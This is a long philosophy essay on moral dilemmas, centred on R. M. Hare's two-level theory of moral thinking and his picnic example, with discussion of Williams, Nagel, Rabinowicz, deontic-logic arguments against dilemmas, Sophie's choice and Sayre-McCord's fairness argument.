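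Guilt, unlike ordinary regret, is directed at oneself, which supports Marcus and Greenspan. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whose book *Moral Dilemmas* (1988) defends their possibility, compares two people at a scene of torture. One has decided, in a desperate conflict, that he must carry it out, while the other looks on and cannot stop it. The bystander does not feel the anguish of the man who chose the torture and did it. This is a good reason to think that the torturer feels more than regret about what happened. But the lorry driver's feeling is also directed at himself, and he did nothing wrong. The torturer differs from the driver in having acted deliberately, against a claim that he knew his victim had. So the question is again what happens to such a claim when a stronger one defeats it.

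### Three later attempts

Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, rejects the premise that self-reproach is rational only after wrongdoing, but accepts that it is rational whichever way the person chose. He notes that those who believe in genuine dilemmas and those who deny them both accept this second claim, but he thinks neither side can explain it. If the student was trapped in a genuine dilemma, he could reasonably feel relieved that he could not have avoided doing wrong. If there are no genuine dilemmas, he seems to have reason to reproach himself only if he believes he chose badly, and perhaps not even then. Likewise, generations of good mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's last theorem, and they would have been foolish to reproach themselves merely because a proof existed.

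Cholbi's own explanation uses Kant's idea of a regulative ideal, an assumption that guides an activity although nobody knows it to be true. On Kant's view, scientists assume that their knowledge can form a unity, and they keep this assumption when two theories fail to fit together. Cholbi argues that people who think about what they ought to do likewise assume that every conflict has a solution, and aim to find it. A very hard conflict reminds them that they may fail. Because the aim is their own, they feel that they have let themselves down, even if they believe that they solved this conflict correctly. This explanation does not commit Cholbi to a view on whether genuine dilemmas exist.

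He also uses this to explain why bystanders do not usually blame people for such choices. A friend who thinks the student should have stayed at home may still feel sympathy rather than disapproval, because the conflict was the student's to resolve. This is a good observation about onlookers, but the student's mother is not an onlooker, and she may well reproach him.

The main weakness of Cholbi's account is that it gets the object of the feeling wrong in most cases. The student feels guilty towards his mother, and it would be odd if he were mainly troubled by the prospects of practical reason. Cholbi concedes something like this about the mother in *Sophie's Choice*, whom a Nazi guard forces to choose which of her two children will live. He says that her anguish comes largely from her personal concerns and that she was probably not thinking about his ideal at all. The account also explains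 little about the feeling in easy conflicts. A father who knows at once that he should show his friend round Oxford has no reason to fear that the conflict cannot be solved, but he still feels bad about his children.

Fives complained that Williams needs to explain why it is appropriate to regret a defeated duty, and he tries to supply a reason himself. Opponents of Williams say that a duty may apply to a situation but binds the person in it only if nothing defeats it. Fives replies that this is true of some duties and not of others. Suppose a killer knocks at the door looking for his victim, and a lie is the only way to prevent the murder. The duty to tell the truth is defeated and nothing is left of it, so there is nothing to regret. But sometimes a person ought, all things considered, to lie to someone who does deserve the truth, and then he should feel guilty. Similarly, someone who misses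 an appointment with a friend in order to help an accident victim still has a duty to the friend, because the friend has not released him from his promise.

These cases seem right, but Fives does not state a general rule that separates them, and without one it is hard to know when regret is due. The killer has no claim to the truth, and a friend who releases someone from a promise gives up his claim. Both cases suggest that the duty is absent because there is no claim, not because a stronger duty outweighs it. If that is the pattern, an outweighed duty still binds unless the person to whom it is owed never had a claim, or has lost it or given it up. This would explain why the student should feel something particular about his mother. It would not show that he was in a genuine dilemma, because a duty that still binds him may be the weaker of the two.

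Kahn (2011), in *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy*, starts from the same distinction between outweighing a duty and cancelling it. A friend who rings to call off lunch cancels my duty to meet him, whereas that duty is outweighed if I miss lunch to help at an accident. Kahn explains one kind of moral conflict with a thought experiment called Crash Drive, and holds that the main person in it should respond with regret. If regret is enough, the argument for genuine dilemmas lacks a premise it needs, that remorse or guilt is appropriate.

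Kahn mainly targets a criticism that Williams began and Jonathan Dancy later expanded, that modern moral theories such as Kant's cannot make sense of conflict and regret. Kahn argues that at least some theories with this structure can. If one duty was decisive but the other still counted for something, the agent has a reason for regret that does not depend on any mistake. But if a theory finds the right act by adding up every consideration, it may be hard to explain what remains to regret, because the losing consideration has already been counted. Hare's treatment of the picnic could fit either kind of theory, since he drops the verdict in the children's favour, as if his friend's visit had cancelled it, but keeps the principle behind it.

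## How does Hare's two-level theory settle a clash of duties?

Hare can drop the verdict in his children's favour but keep the principle behind it because his theory assigns them to different kinds of moral thinking. In intuitive thinking, a person applies principles they already have, without working the case out afresh. Critical thinking, Hare claims, uses only logic and the facts, not moral intuitions. When the principles clash, a person has to use critical thinking to decide between them.

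### Why the principles people learn are bound to clash

Hare calls the principles of intuitive thinking prima facie principles, and thinks they have to be simple and general. One reason is that people have to learn them. Beyond a certain complexity, nobody can state a principle in a sentence of manageable length, and although people can learn some things they cannot put into words, there is a limit to that too. A second reason is that people have to use the principles in new situations, which resemble the old ones only in certain respects. Hare compares doing without such principles to driving a car after forgetting everything one had learnt about driving, and deciding afresh at each moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake.

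Simple principles also protect people from their own biased reasoning. A man who could get out of trouble by lying finds it easy to believe that the lie will do him a lot of good and hardly hurt anybody. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993) reports in *Logic, Facts and Representation* that Hare held that people who do not rely on general principles much of the time are constantly tempted to engage in special pleading. For this reason Hare dislikes the name "rules of thumb". A gunner uses a rule of thumb to save time and thought and feels no compunction about dropping it, whereas Hare wants principles that people find hard to break.

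Each such principle applies because of a few features of a situation, and one situation can have features that bring in two principles. Hare ought to take the children because he promised, and he ought to show his friend round because his friend will otherwise be bitterly disappointed. His parents could have taught him an exception for visitors from Australia, but then some other case would have caused trouble, and a principle with enough exceptions to avoid every clash would be too long to learn. Hare adds that any situation can raise the question of whether it differs from earlier ones in some way that matters, and a clash only makes that question obvious. A person might obey a simple principle that no other principle opposes and still do the wrong thing.

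Hare thinks it would be circular to settle a clash of duties by asking himself which duty seems weightier, because his answer would depend on his upbringing and past decisions, which the clash has called into question. He is equally dissatisfied with philosophers who talk of weighing intuitions against one another, or of adjusting them until they reach a "reflective equilibrium", because they do not explain how to do it. He thinks that with a detailed enough description and a select enough audience, one can always find prejudices to support any solution.

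The charge of circularity is not quite fair, because someone who doubts one intuition can test it against others that he does not doubt. Hare needs the stronger claim that all of a person's intuitions are suspect at once because they have the same source. That may be true, but it only gives us a reason to want another method, and Hare still has to show that critical thinking does not rely on moral intuitions.

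### Universal principles and general principles

Hare's theory depends on distinguishing "universal" from "general", two words that people often use interchangeably. A universal principle mentions no particular person, whereas a general one covers a wide range of cases. Generality is a matter of degree, and its opposite is specificity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hare's clarity on this point as his most important indisputable contribution to philosophy.

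The principle "One ought to keep one's promises" is universal and very general. The principle "Anyone who has promised his children a picnic, and whose lifelong friend is in town for that afternoon only, ought to show the friend round" is much more specific but just as universal. It would remain so even if Hare added details until it fitted only cases exactly like his own.

The principles people reach by critical thinking can be as specific as people like, because nobody has to learn or reuse them. They never need exceptions, since anything that would justify one is already in the principle. Prima facie principles have to be general, so they sometimes give the wrong answer, and people must be able to break them in a particular case and still hold them. Hare calls such principles overridable.

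Hare used this to answer critics who thought that moral conflict refuted his account of "ought". The principle about promises is still a prescription, because it would require him to take the children on the river if he applied it. He just does not apply it that afternoon. In a footnote he concedes that this changes his earlier view that nothing can override a moral judgment. He now holds that only critical judgments cannot be overridden.

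Hare acknowledges a difficulty with this view. If a person can hold a principle while breaking it for the sake of another principle, he can probably also hold it while breaking it for fun. Hare says that breaking a promise to avoid disappointing his friend closely resembles breaking one to satisfy his own appetites. In both cases the person still believes in keeping promises but has broken one, and only critical thinking distinguishes the justified breach from the lapse.

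### The picnic worked through

Hare begins by describing the situation in universal terms, including each action open to him and its consequences but no names. He admits that a complete description is possible only in theory. Then he imagines himself in the place of the friend, the friend's wife and each of the children in turn, with that person's preferences, and looks for the judgment that is best for them all.

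Hare gives no figures for the picnic, but invented ones will show how this works. Suppose two children are waiting to go. The numbers below measure how strongly each person prefers that Hare cancel the picnic and show his friend the colleges. A negative number means the person would rather he kept his promise.

| Person | The afternoon itself | Weakened trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +4 | 0 | +4 |
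| Friend's wife | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Hare | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Elder child | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Younger child | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| **Sum** | **+2** | **−3** | **−1** |

If only the afternoon counts, the sum is +2, and Hare ought to show his friend round. But the children may learn to rely less on what their father tells them, and both they and he will mind this later. If we put this loss at 1 for each of the three, the sum falls to −1 and he ought to keep his promise. If other people heard about it and began to take promises less seriously, we would have to add rows for them to the table too.

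Hare also has more than two options. Suppose he explains the problem to the children and takes them on the river the next day. Each child might then lose only 1, and nobody need trust him less. The sum for this plan is +5, higher than for cancelling the picnic (−1) or keeping the promise as it stands (0). So a father can conclude by critical thinking that he should make it up to his children, because they will be happier and will go on believing him. Williams, however, thought the father had something to make up for because he had promised. The table has rows only for people, so the promise affects the sum only through what they want.

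These sums depend on the assumption that we can measure different people's preferences on one scale. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, calls this assumption highly contentious and says that Hare more or less takes it for granted. The sums could also come out equal, in which case critical thinking may not have settled anything.

### Why add the preferences up?

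Even with a common scale, Hare has to explain why the person deciding should add the preferences together. In *Moral Thinking* he starts with a motorist who wants to move someone else's bicycle so that he can park his car. The cyclist mildly objects. If the bicycle were the motorist's own, he would compare the trouble of moving it with the trouble of not parking, and do what he wanted more. Hare argues that the same holds in the real case once the motorist fully understands what the cyclist wants, because he will then have an equally strong preference about what should happen to him if he were the cyclist. He can therefore settle the conflict as he would any other between his own preferences.

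The philosopher Allan Gibbard called the crucial step "conditional reflection". This is the principle that if I fully know what I would want in some situation, I must now want the same thing, equally strongly, for that situation. Hare thought this followed from the meaning of "I", since to think of somebody as me is already to care whether he gets what he wants. Rabinowicz doubts that the principle is always true. Someone can know that he would want to cause pain if he were a sadist, without now wanting to cause pain in that situation.

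The argument has a further gap, because the motorist's two preferences do not conflict on their own. He wants to move the bicycle in the actual situation, and he wants it left alone in an imaginary situation where he is the cyclist. Moving it today satisfies the first preference without frustrating the second. They conflict only if he must prescribe the same thing for both situations, as universalizability requires. He can then try extending each preference to both situations and see which survives. With two people this works, because the stronger preference survives.

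Comparing preferences two at a time can give the wrong result when three people are involved. Rabinowicz imagines that he wants to cycle to his department, with strength 4, while two students waiting there want him to come by car, with strengths 3 and 2. His preference for cycling is stronger than the preference he would have in either student's place, so it wins each comparison. But the students' preferences add up to 5, so a utilitarian would tell him to drive. The method fails because it never adds their preferences together.

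Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg tried to repair the argument geometrically. They represented the three preferences as the point (+4, −3, −2) and looked for the nearest point whose three coordinates are the same. If we measure distance in the ordinary way, each coordinate of that point is the average of the three preferences, −1/3. Since this is negative, he should drive. But other ways of measuring distance do not always yield the average, and Rabinowicz could not explain why the ordinary way should be the right one.

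Rabinowicz now thinks that a suggestion by Daniel Elstein may well be better. The person first turns each preference into an "ought" that applies to all the situations but can be outweighed. In so far as Rabinowicz wants to cycle, he ought to cycle, and in so far as a student wants him to drive, he ought to drive. The person then balances these judgments and gets 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. This is a more natural account of how people weigh claims. It also matters to the dispute with Williams, because the losing "oughts" are outweighed without being withdrawn, so critical thinking itself leaves a remainder. But that remainder is the claim of a disappointed child, which she would have even if nobody had promised her anything.

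### Choosing the principles to teach

Critical thinking also has to decide which prima facie principles people should have. Hare compares this with deciding whether to make it a rule to wear a seat belt. Some drivers would have been safer without one, for example because the crash would have thrown them clear of a burning car. Hare supposes, for illustration, that a belt reduces the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increases it in 5 per cent. It would still be rational for anyone who wants to escape injury to wear a belt, and foolish to reject the rule because of the man in the burning car.

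Hare says that in morals, as with seat belts, the size of the effects matters as well as their frequency. If the harm done by belts in the 5 per cent were more than nineteen times as great as the harm they prevented in the 95 per cent, it would be better not to wear them. Hare accuses novelists such as D. H. Lawrence of forgetting frequency when they describe unhappy marriages so vividly that readers conclude that nobody should believe in fidelity. He makes a similar complaint about philosophers who object to utilitarianism with the story of a sheriff who hangs an innocent man, knowing that nobody will find out. Such cases hardly ever occur, and a person whose upbringing left him willing to hang the innocent man would do great harm in the situations that actually arise.

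A principle can therefore be good to act on but bad to teach. Price, in the Stanford Encyclopedia, distinguishes a principle's observance utility, the good that comes of people actually following it, from its acceptance utility, which is roughly the good that comes of their intending to follow it. Acceptance utility includes the results of people's mistakes. His example is a principle permitting adultery when a marriage is breaking up anyway. If people followed it exactly, it might do more good than a simple prohibition. But a would-be Don Juan can easily persuade himself that almost any marriage is breaking up, so it may be better for people to believe in the prohibition. Similarly, "keep your promises unless breaking them would do more good" has the higher observance utility, at least if it doesn't make people trust each other less. But a father who has just seen his oldest friend at the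 door may misjudge whether breaking his promise would do more good.

Critical thinking selects the principles whose acceptance would bring people's actions closest to what they would do if they could always think critically. Hare says that a Kantian could choose principles in much the same way, by asking which maxims would lead people to act most nearly as the categorical imperative requires. So one can accept the two levels without being a utilitarian.

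A principle's acceptance utility also depends on who will accept it. Hare wrote that if he were as saintly as Albert Schweitzer or Mother Teresa, he might have much more exacting principles. Thomas Nagel, reviewing *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books, thought that this asked too little of people. He argued that if Hare sees nothing wrong in being less selfless than Schweitzer, he has let his natural preference for himself and his family override what impartial thinking asks of him. Hare could reply that a principle nobody will live by does no good, but his readers may wonder how much reluctance is enough to excuse them.

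### Archangels and proles

Hare explains how the two levels fit together by imagining two extreme characters. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses. He can take in all the properties of a new situation at once, see the consequences of every alternative, and arrive at a universal prescription that he can accept whatever his own role in the situation. He needs no learnt principles or good habits. The prole, whose name Hare took from Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, cannot think critically even when he has time to, so he has to get his principles from other people, by education or imitation. Hare thinks everyone resembles each of these characters to some degree and at different times.

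For Hare, the right act is the one the archangel would choose. But a person who tries to think like an archangel without the necessary powers will often choose something else, so it may be more rational for him to follow his principles. Hare says we cannot learn from philosophy when to think in which way. That depends on how much time, knowledge and self-control a person has on a given occasion, and people have to know themselves well enough to judge. Those who overrate themselves may end up as fallen archangels. Hare insists only that people cannot all think like proles all the time, because somebody has to choose the principles, unless God does it and reveals the results through our consciences.

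This advice is sensible when only one principle applies, since a person who distrusts his own reasoning can fall back on that principle. When two principles clash, he has to choose between them, and he may have little time and a strong interest in the result. Hare's friend is in Oxford only for the afternoon, and Hare would presumably enjoy showing him the colleges. If Hare tries to add up everyone's preferences when the friend arrives, he may well overrate his friend's disappointment and underrate the children's. He can still use critical thinking afterwards to judge whether he was right, but at the time he can be only as sure of his choice as the thinking he managed to do allows.

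### Does the word "ought" settle so much?

Critical thinking is supposed to appeal only to logic and the facts, but Nagel denied that it does. He accepted much of what Hare said about the two levels, including his answer to critics who use bizarre examples. But he thought Hare had smuggled a moral intuition into his account of what moral words mean, namely that one ought not to prefer one's own lesser good to somebody else's greater good. Nagel thought this intuition respectable, but some people do not share it.

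Nagel describes a libertarian who thinks it wrong to tax people in order to support poor single mothers, and a socialist who thinks it right. The libertarian accepts that it would be wrong to tax others to feed him if he were one of the children. The socialist would tax the rich whoever they were. Both prescribe universally, yet they disagree. If Hare is right, at least one of them has a fact wrong or has made a mistake in logic, and they could settle which social system to support by finding out which would best satisfy everyone's preferences. Nagel thinks they disagree about morality itself. Most people, even those who agree with Hare's moral views, would not accuse either of them of misusing the word "ought".

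Nagel objects to two steps in Hare's argument. Someone who has imagined himself in everyone's position and acquired all their preferences need not combine them by adding them up. And when he has decided what he wants to happen universally, he need not prescribe it. He might instead ask what anybody in the situation would have reason to do, and conclude that people may give extra weight to their own concerns. Hare thought that people who argue about a moral question without being confused accept the same requirement of impartiality and differ over what follows from it. In *The Foundations of Impartiality*, Nagel (1988) argues that some of them differ over how strict the requirement is and how to interpret it.

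Hare replied that we come to moral philosophy with questions, which we ask in words that already have a meaning. If we give "ought" another meaning, we are asking a different question, not finding a better answer to "What ought I to do?" He also left people free to make no moral judgments at all, so the logic of "ought" constrains only those who use the word.

Lebon, in *Hare and Moral Thinking*, tests this reply with a fable. A totalitarian government takes over Britain, and its propaganda succeeds so well that "You ought to do it, though the State forbids it" comes to sound like a contradiction. If Hare had grown up there, he would have concluded from an honest study of the language that he ought to do whatever the State prescribed. He could say that "ought" had become corrupted and that our word is more serviceable, but if by that he means morally better, he is relying on a moral intuition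 after all. Lebon adds that other moral philosophers are no better placed, since intuitions about morality have no final authority either.

The reply works against somebody who wants to change the subject, but it does not answer Nagel, who thinks that the libertarian and the socialist are both asking Hare's question, in the ordinary sense of the words, and giving different answers. To show that one of them does not understand "ought", Hare would need evidence from the way people speak, and that evidence seems to be against him.

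Part of Hare's method may still survive. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, concludes that a more modest argument of Hare's type does not lead to utilitarianism by itself but does put important limits on the moral judgments people can make. The picnic suggests what these limits might be. A father who cancels it because he would rather read the newspaper will find it hard to prescribe the same for a case in which he is the child. But another father might keep his promise, even though the sum in the table favours his friend, because he thinks a promise to a child counts for more than a visitor's pleasure. He may be perfectly willing to miss the colleges if he is ever the friend. Hare would have to say that this father has overlooked a fact or made a mistake in logic, but it is hard to find either error.

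## Can there be clashes that no thinking could settle?

Hare thought that someone who knew the facts and made no mistakes in reasoning could settle any clash of duties. He would be wrong if there were genuine dilemmas, in which a person does wrong whatever she does. Some philosophers think logic alone rules out such dilemmas. Their two arguments start from the same three claims, which any believer in genuine dilemmas will make about a case like that of Sartre's student: he ought to join the Free French, he ought to stay with his mother, and he cannot do both.

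### Two ways to derive a contradiction

The ability argument adds two principles to these claims. The first is that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do what he cannot do. The second is agglomeration, the principle about combining duties that Williams gave up. McConnell set the argument out line by line in 1978. Let A stand for joining and B for staying, and write O for "he ought to", C for "he can" and ¬ for "not".

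| Line | In symbols | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(A) | He ought to join. | Starting claim |
| 2 | O(B) | He ought to stay. | Starting claim |
| 3 | ¬C(A & B) | He cannot do both. | Starting claim |
| 4 | O(A & B) → C(A & B) | If he ought to do both, he can do both. | "Ought" implies "can" |
| 5 | (O(A) & O(B)) → O(A & B) | If he ought to do each, he ought to do both. | Agglomeration |
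| 6 | O(A & B) | He ought to do both. | Lines 1, 2 and 5 |
| 7 | ¬O(A & B) | It is not the case that he ought to do both. | Lines 3 and 4 |

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so anyone who accepts both principles has to give up one of the starting claims.

The prohibition argument uses two different principles. The first is that morality cannot both require and forbid the same act. The second is that if doing one thing makes another necessary, a duty to do the first implies a duty to do the second. For example, a witness who ought to testify in London on Monday ought to travel to London. The argument keeps lines 1 to 3 and continues as follows, with □ for "necessarily".

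| Line | In symbols | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | □(B → ¬A) | Necessarily, if he stays, he does not join. | Line 3 |
| 5 | □(B → ¬A) → (O(B) → O(¬A)) | If staying makes not joining necessary, then if he ought to stay, he ought not to join. | The rule about necessity |
| 6 | O(¬A) | He ought not to join. | Lines 2, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | O(A) → ¬O(¬A) | If he ought to join, it is not the case that he ought not to. | Morality cannot both require and forbid an act |
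| 8 | ¬O(¬A) | It is not the case that he ought not to join. | Lines 1 and 7 |

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. The argument needs line 7 because "he ought to join" and "he ought not to join" are not yet contradictory. The contradictory of "he ought to join" is "it is not the case that he ought to join". W. D. Ross seems to have missed this. Sayre-McCord answers him by comparing the pair to "it is possible for me to leave the room" and "it is possible for me not to leave the room", which do not contradict each other.

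Most of the debate has concerned the ability argument, perhaps because of Williams's influence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the principles of the prohibition argument harder to give up. The principle behind line 7 follows from two others that seem true because of what the words mean: a person may do whatever he is obliged to do, and he may do something only if he has no obligation not to do it. Even E. J. Lemmon, a logician who believed in dilemmas, thought that a logic of duty without line 7 would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

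### What each side gives up

Williams stops the ability argument at line 5. He says that an agent who understands his situation thinks that he ought to do each thing, but not that he ought to do both, just as he can do each but not both. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen also gave up agglomeration.

Beirlaen objects that people need agglomeration when their duties do not clash. He borrows an example from the logician John Horty. By law Smith ought either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. Everyone would conclude that he ought to perform alternative service. But in the usual logic we can only infer this after combining his two duties into a single duty both to fight or serve and not to fight. If we reject agglomeration altogether, as Williams does, we cannot combine them.

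Beirlaen's remedy is to combine two duties into a duty to do both only when the person can carry out both. Suppose Mary has promised to meet one friend at the gym at seven and another at the airport at ten. She can do both, so she ought to do both. If she has promised to be in both places at seven, she has a duty to keep each promise but no duty to keep both. This seems to be what Williams should have said, since his reasons for doubting agglomeration all came from cases of conflict.

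However, neither Williams's remedy nor Beirlaen's affects the prohibition argument, which does not use agglomeration. A common response is to reject line 5, and there are independent reasons to doubt the rule about necessity. A passer-by ought to help a man whom thieves have robbed. He cannot help a robbed man unless somebody has robbed the man, so by the rule it ought to be the case that somebody robbed him. Logicians call this the Good Samaritan paradox.

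The rule is also stronger than it looks, because line 5 has to cover physical as well as logical necessity. Logicians usually accept the rule for what follows by logic alone, but no law of logic stops a man from both joining the army and staying at home. The location of the fighting prevents him from doing both. Beirlaen could keep the rule for logical necessity, which is all that Smith's case requires, and reject it for physical necessity.

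He has good reason to do so, because the strong rule and his restricted agglomeration together have an absurd result. If the student ought to join, then he ought to join or paint the kitchen, since he cannot join without doing one of the two. He also ought to stay. He can carry out both duties by staying and painting, so we may combine them. But he cannot join if he stays, so he can carry out the combined duty only by painting, and therefore he ought to paint the kitchen. The same reasoning gives him a duty to do anything else he could do at home.

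Rejecting the strong rule also means losing some ordinary inferences about duty. Suppose Smith is not a pacifist but ought to stay near his sick mother, and could do his alternative service at the local hospital. We would still conclude that he ought to serve there. But only geography prevents him from both fighting and staying near her, so without the strong rule the conclusion does not follow by logic alone. Believers in dilemmas can avoid contradiction, but they have not found it easy to do so without losing such inferences.

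Lemmon and Roger Trigg instead answered the ability argument by giving up "ought" implies "can". Their view has some support, since a man who gambles away money he owes cannot repay it on Friday, but it would be strange if this ended his duty to repay it. The gambler, however, made himself unable to pay. McConnell sets aside cases in which a person is trapped through his own wrongdoing, such as knowingly making two conflicting promises, and Aquinas had made much the same distinction. The student is not to blame for the war or for his mother's loneliness, so the gambler's case does little to show that the student has a duty he cannot carry out.

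Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman keep the principles and deny the starting claims. On their view, at most one of the student's two duties holds once everything is taken into account. McConnell does not think they have to say which one. Historians may have evidence for each of two incompatible hypotheses and not know which is true, but this gives us no reason to think that neither is. Still, if one person rejects agglomeration only because it conflicts with dilemmas, and another rejects dilemmas only because they conflict with agglomeration, neither can win the argument by insisting on their own premises.

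Ruth Barcan Marcus's claim that a moral code can produce dilemmas and still be consistent depends on her definition of consistency. She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this definition to a defence lawyer who must keep her client's confidences but must also tell the court if he commits perjury. Her rules are consistent because there is a possible world in which clients never commit perjury, but she still faces a dilemma when her own client lies on oath.

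Marcus's definition is right but limited. It answers people who think a code that produces dilemmas must contradict itself. It does not block either derivation, since both concern what a person ought to do in the actual world. It also does not address the more practical worry that a code is supposed to help people decide. In a dilemma, the code requires two actions that the person cannot both do, and it gives no further guidance.

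### How Hare escapes

Hare does not discuss the two derivations in "Moral Conflicts", but he can answer both by asking which kind of thinking lines 1 and 2 come from. If they come from intuitive thinking, Hare can accept both lines, because the student has two prima facie principles and each applies to his case. But the principles needed to complete the derivations do not hold for intuitive thinking. When Hare imagines lying to the guards at the Berlin Wall, he is sure that he ought to lie but thinks, in another sense of "ought", that he ought not to. Since a person can hold an overridable principle without acting on it, two such principles can oppose each other in one case without contradiction.

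If lines 1 and 2 are conclusions of critical thinking, nothing overrides them, so a person who accepted both would be telling himself to do what he cannot do. Hare would then agree with Conee that at least one of the lines is false. He therefore agrees in part with Williams about the principles people bring to a conflict, and in part with Williams's opponents about the verdict.

This answer assumes that critical thinking never produces conflicting verdicts, and Hare needs a reason to be sure of that. A single supreme principle does not guarantee it. Sayre-McCord points out that if morality consisted only of the rule that people must always keep their promises, anyone who had made two conflicting promises would face a dilemma. Hare's test is safer because it ranks the possible acts. If a person only has to do what is best, all in all, for everyone concerned, and some possible act is at least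 as good as every other, she can always do what she ought.

One can accept this reasoning without being a utilitarian. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* describes a view on which a person compares the reasons for each act and ought to do whatever the stronger reasons favour. The stronger reasons cannot favour both of two competing acts, so she can never have to do both.

Anyone who believes in dilemmas should therefore question the ranking. Perhaps duties to one's country and duties to one's mother have such different sources that nobody can measure them against each other. The student's hesitation gives this some support. If his two options were exactly equal, a small improvement in one should decide the matter. But if he learnt that he was slightly more likely to be of use at the front, he might reasonably be just as torn as before. Hare would say that the student has not finished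 working out how much each outcome matters to the people affected. This answer depends on Hare's assumption, which logic does not establish, that the strengths of different people's preferences all fit on one scale.

### Sophie's choice

In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard makes Sophie choose which of her two children will live and tells her that both will die if she refuses. A single principle, that a mother must protect her children, applies equally to both, so she cannot settle the choice by ranking one principle above another. In the student's case, one could at least hope to find that one duty outranks the other.

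Zimmerman and other opponents of dilemmas reply that Sophie has, all things considered, a single duty to save one child or the other, which she can carry out, rather than a separate duty to save each. People already think this way about easier cases. Someone who can afford to support only one of several good charities does nothing wrong by choosing one, and if two strangers are drowning and a bystander can reach only one, few would say that she does wrong by failing to save the other.

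These comparisons are weaker than they look. Sayre-McCord himself separates genuine dilemmas from choices among needy people, none of whom has a special claim on the person choosing. The strangers have at most the claim on the bystander that anyone has, while each of Sophie's children has a claim on her in particular. The reply may still be right about what she ought to do, but the fact that we easily accept it for strangers does not show that it is the whole truth about a mother's choice.

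Hare's test gives the same answer as Zimmerman's, though "Moral Conflicts" does not consider ties. Suppose, with invented figures, that each child wants to live with strength 10 and that Sophie wants each of them to live with strength 5. Saving either child then satisfies preferences with a total strength of 15, and refusing to choose satisfies none, so Sophie may not refuse. But she has no more reason to prescribe that a mother in her position save the elder child than the younger, even when she imagines herself as each child in turn. The test therefore supports only the judgment that she ought to save one of them.

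Critical thinking always leaves a person something she may do, but it does not always tell her which thing to do. If a clash counts as settled only when thinking picks out one act, no amount of thinking would settle Sophie's case, even for an archangel. On Hare's view, she still does nothing wrong whichever child she saves. People often define a genuine dilemma as a conflict in which neither duty overrides the other, and a tie like hers fits that definition. But they often also assume that a person in such a conflict must do wrong, which is false on Hare's view.

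The utilitarian Richard Brandt accepted this openly. According to *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, he held that people could always calculate either that one act was right or that it did not matter which they did. "It did not matter" is a poor description of Sophie's choice. The calculation shows that she has no better reason to save one child than the other, but which child dies still matters enormously to her and to each of them.

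Sayre-McCord argues that a person who settles a tie by tossing a coin might do her duty but still decide in the wrong way. She might, for instance, have shirked checking that both choices were permissible, or have failed to appreciate what was at stake. Hare could say something similar about upbringing. Parents who found it easy to toss a coin over their children would probably make worse decisions in ordinary situations where there is no tie.

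Lisa Tessman, who discusses Sophie in *Moral Failure* (2015), rejects the principle that "ought" implies "can". She thinks a person can often make up for neglecting a duty, or the good done instead takes its place. But nothing can replace or compensate for some losses, and on her view a requirement to prevent such a loss remains even when a person cannot meet it. Sophie is still required to save each child, so she fails whatever she does.

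This explains why Sophie's case seems so unlike the choice between charities. But a loss that nothing can make up for may still be smaller than another. Nothing could compensate Sophie for the death of one child, yet the death of both would be worse, so she has to choose. Tessman can agree that Sophie should choose and still say that she has failed the child she did not save. Hare could not say that she ought to have saved both, at least as the conclusion of critical thinking, because he uses "ought" to prescribe actions, and nobody can sincerely tell herself to save both children when she knows she cannot. He could say that the principle she learnt still applies to both children and that no decent mother could rid herself of it. Whether this is enough depends on whether the dead child had a claim beyond the wish to live, since Hare's method counts that wish only as a preference.

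### Would it be unfair if there were genuine dilemmas?

Sayre-McCord finds both derivations attractive but inconclusive, because believers in dilemmas can reject a principle in each without contradicting themselves. His own argument is moral, and starts from the reaction that calling Sophie a wrongdoer mistakes a victim for an offender. Creatures would have a legitimate complaint against a god who arranged the world so that they could not keep all his commandments and then condemned them for breaking some. So would people under a legal system in which every possible act was a crime.

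Sayre-McCord then constructs what he calls a fairer counterpart to any moral theory that allows dilemmas. The two theories are the same except that where the original gives a person two duties she cannot carry out together, the counterpart gives her a single duty to do one or the other. The counterpart keeps the original's values, its principles and nearly all the evidence for them, but no longer demands the impossible. Most believers in dilemmas agree that such demands are unfair, which is partly why they find dilemmas tragic. By their own standards, then, the fairer counterpart is the better theory, unless something else of value is lost.

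Sayre-McCord's favorite objection to his own view is that he has described a better morality, not given a better description of morality as it is. Suppose some friends work out what the law of their country is, then agree on a fairer set of laws. They have no reason to revise their account of the existing law. Sayre-McCord accepts this about law but thinks morality is different. If the friends had worked out the principles of morality and then found fairer ones, they would have reason to think they had got the principles wrong.

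This is plausible, because finding out what morality requires partly involves finding out which principles deserve our allegiance. Hare could easily accept the idea, since he too thought that people should choose their prima facie principles by asking which it would be best for them to have. But a realist such as Foot might reply that an obligation can exist whether or not it is fair that someone has it. A man whose parents both fall ill has heavier duties than his brother who lives abroad. This may be unfair, but his parents still need looking after.

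Sayre-McCord can answer that something of value would be lost if the man had fewer duties, whereas in a dilemma nothing would be, since the person cannot do both things anyway. His argument therefore depends on whether anything of value is lost in changing to the fairer counterpart. He admits that the change may sacrifice too much for anyone whose most basic principles entail the conflicting duties, because that person would have to alter the principles themselves. Tessman appears to be in this position. Someone who thinks that Sophie's second child had an absolute claim on his mother will not agree that nothing is lost when the theory drops that claim.

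Sayre-McCord also argues only against dilemmas in his own strong sense, in which a person deserves blame or guilt whatever she does. He allows that someone who rightly breaks a promise may still owe an apology or compensation, so his argument is compatible with most of what Williams said about broken promises. The children who missed their picnic can still have a complaint against their father, even if nobody condemns him for failing to do the impossible.

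## Why does Hare want us to feel compunction when we have chosen rightly?

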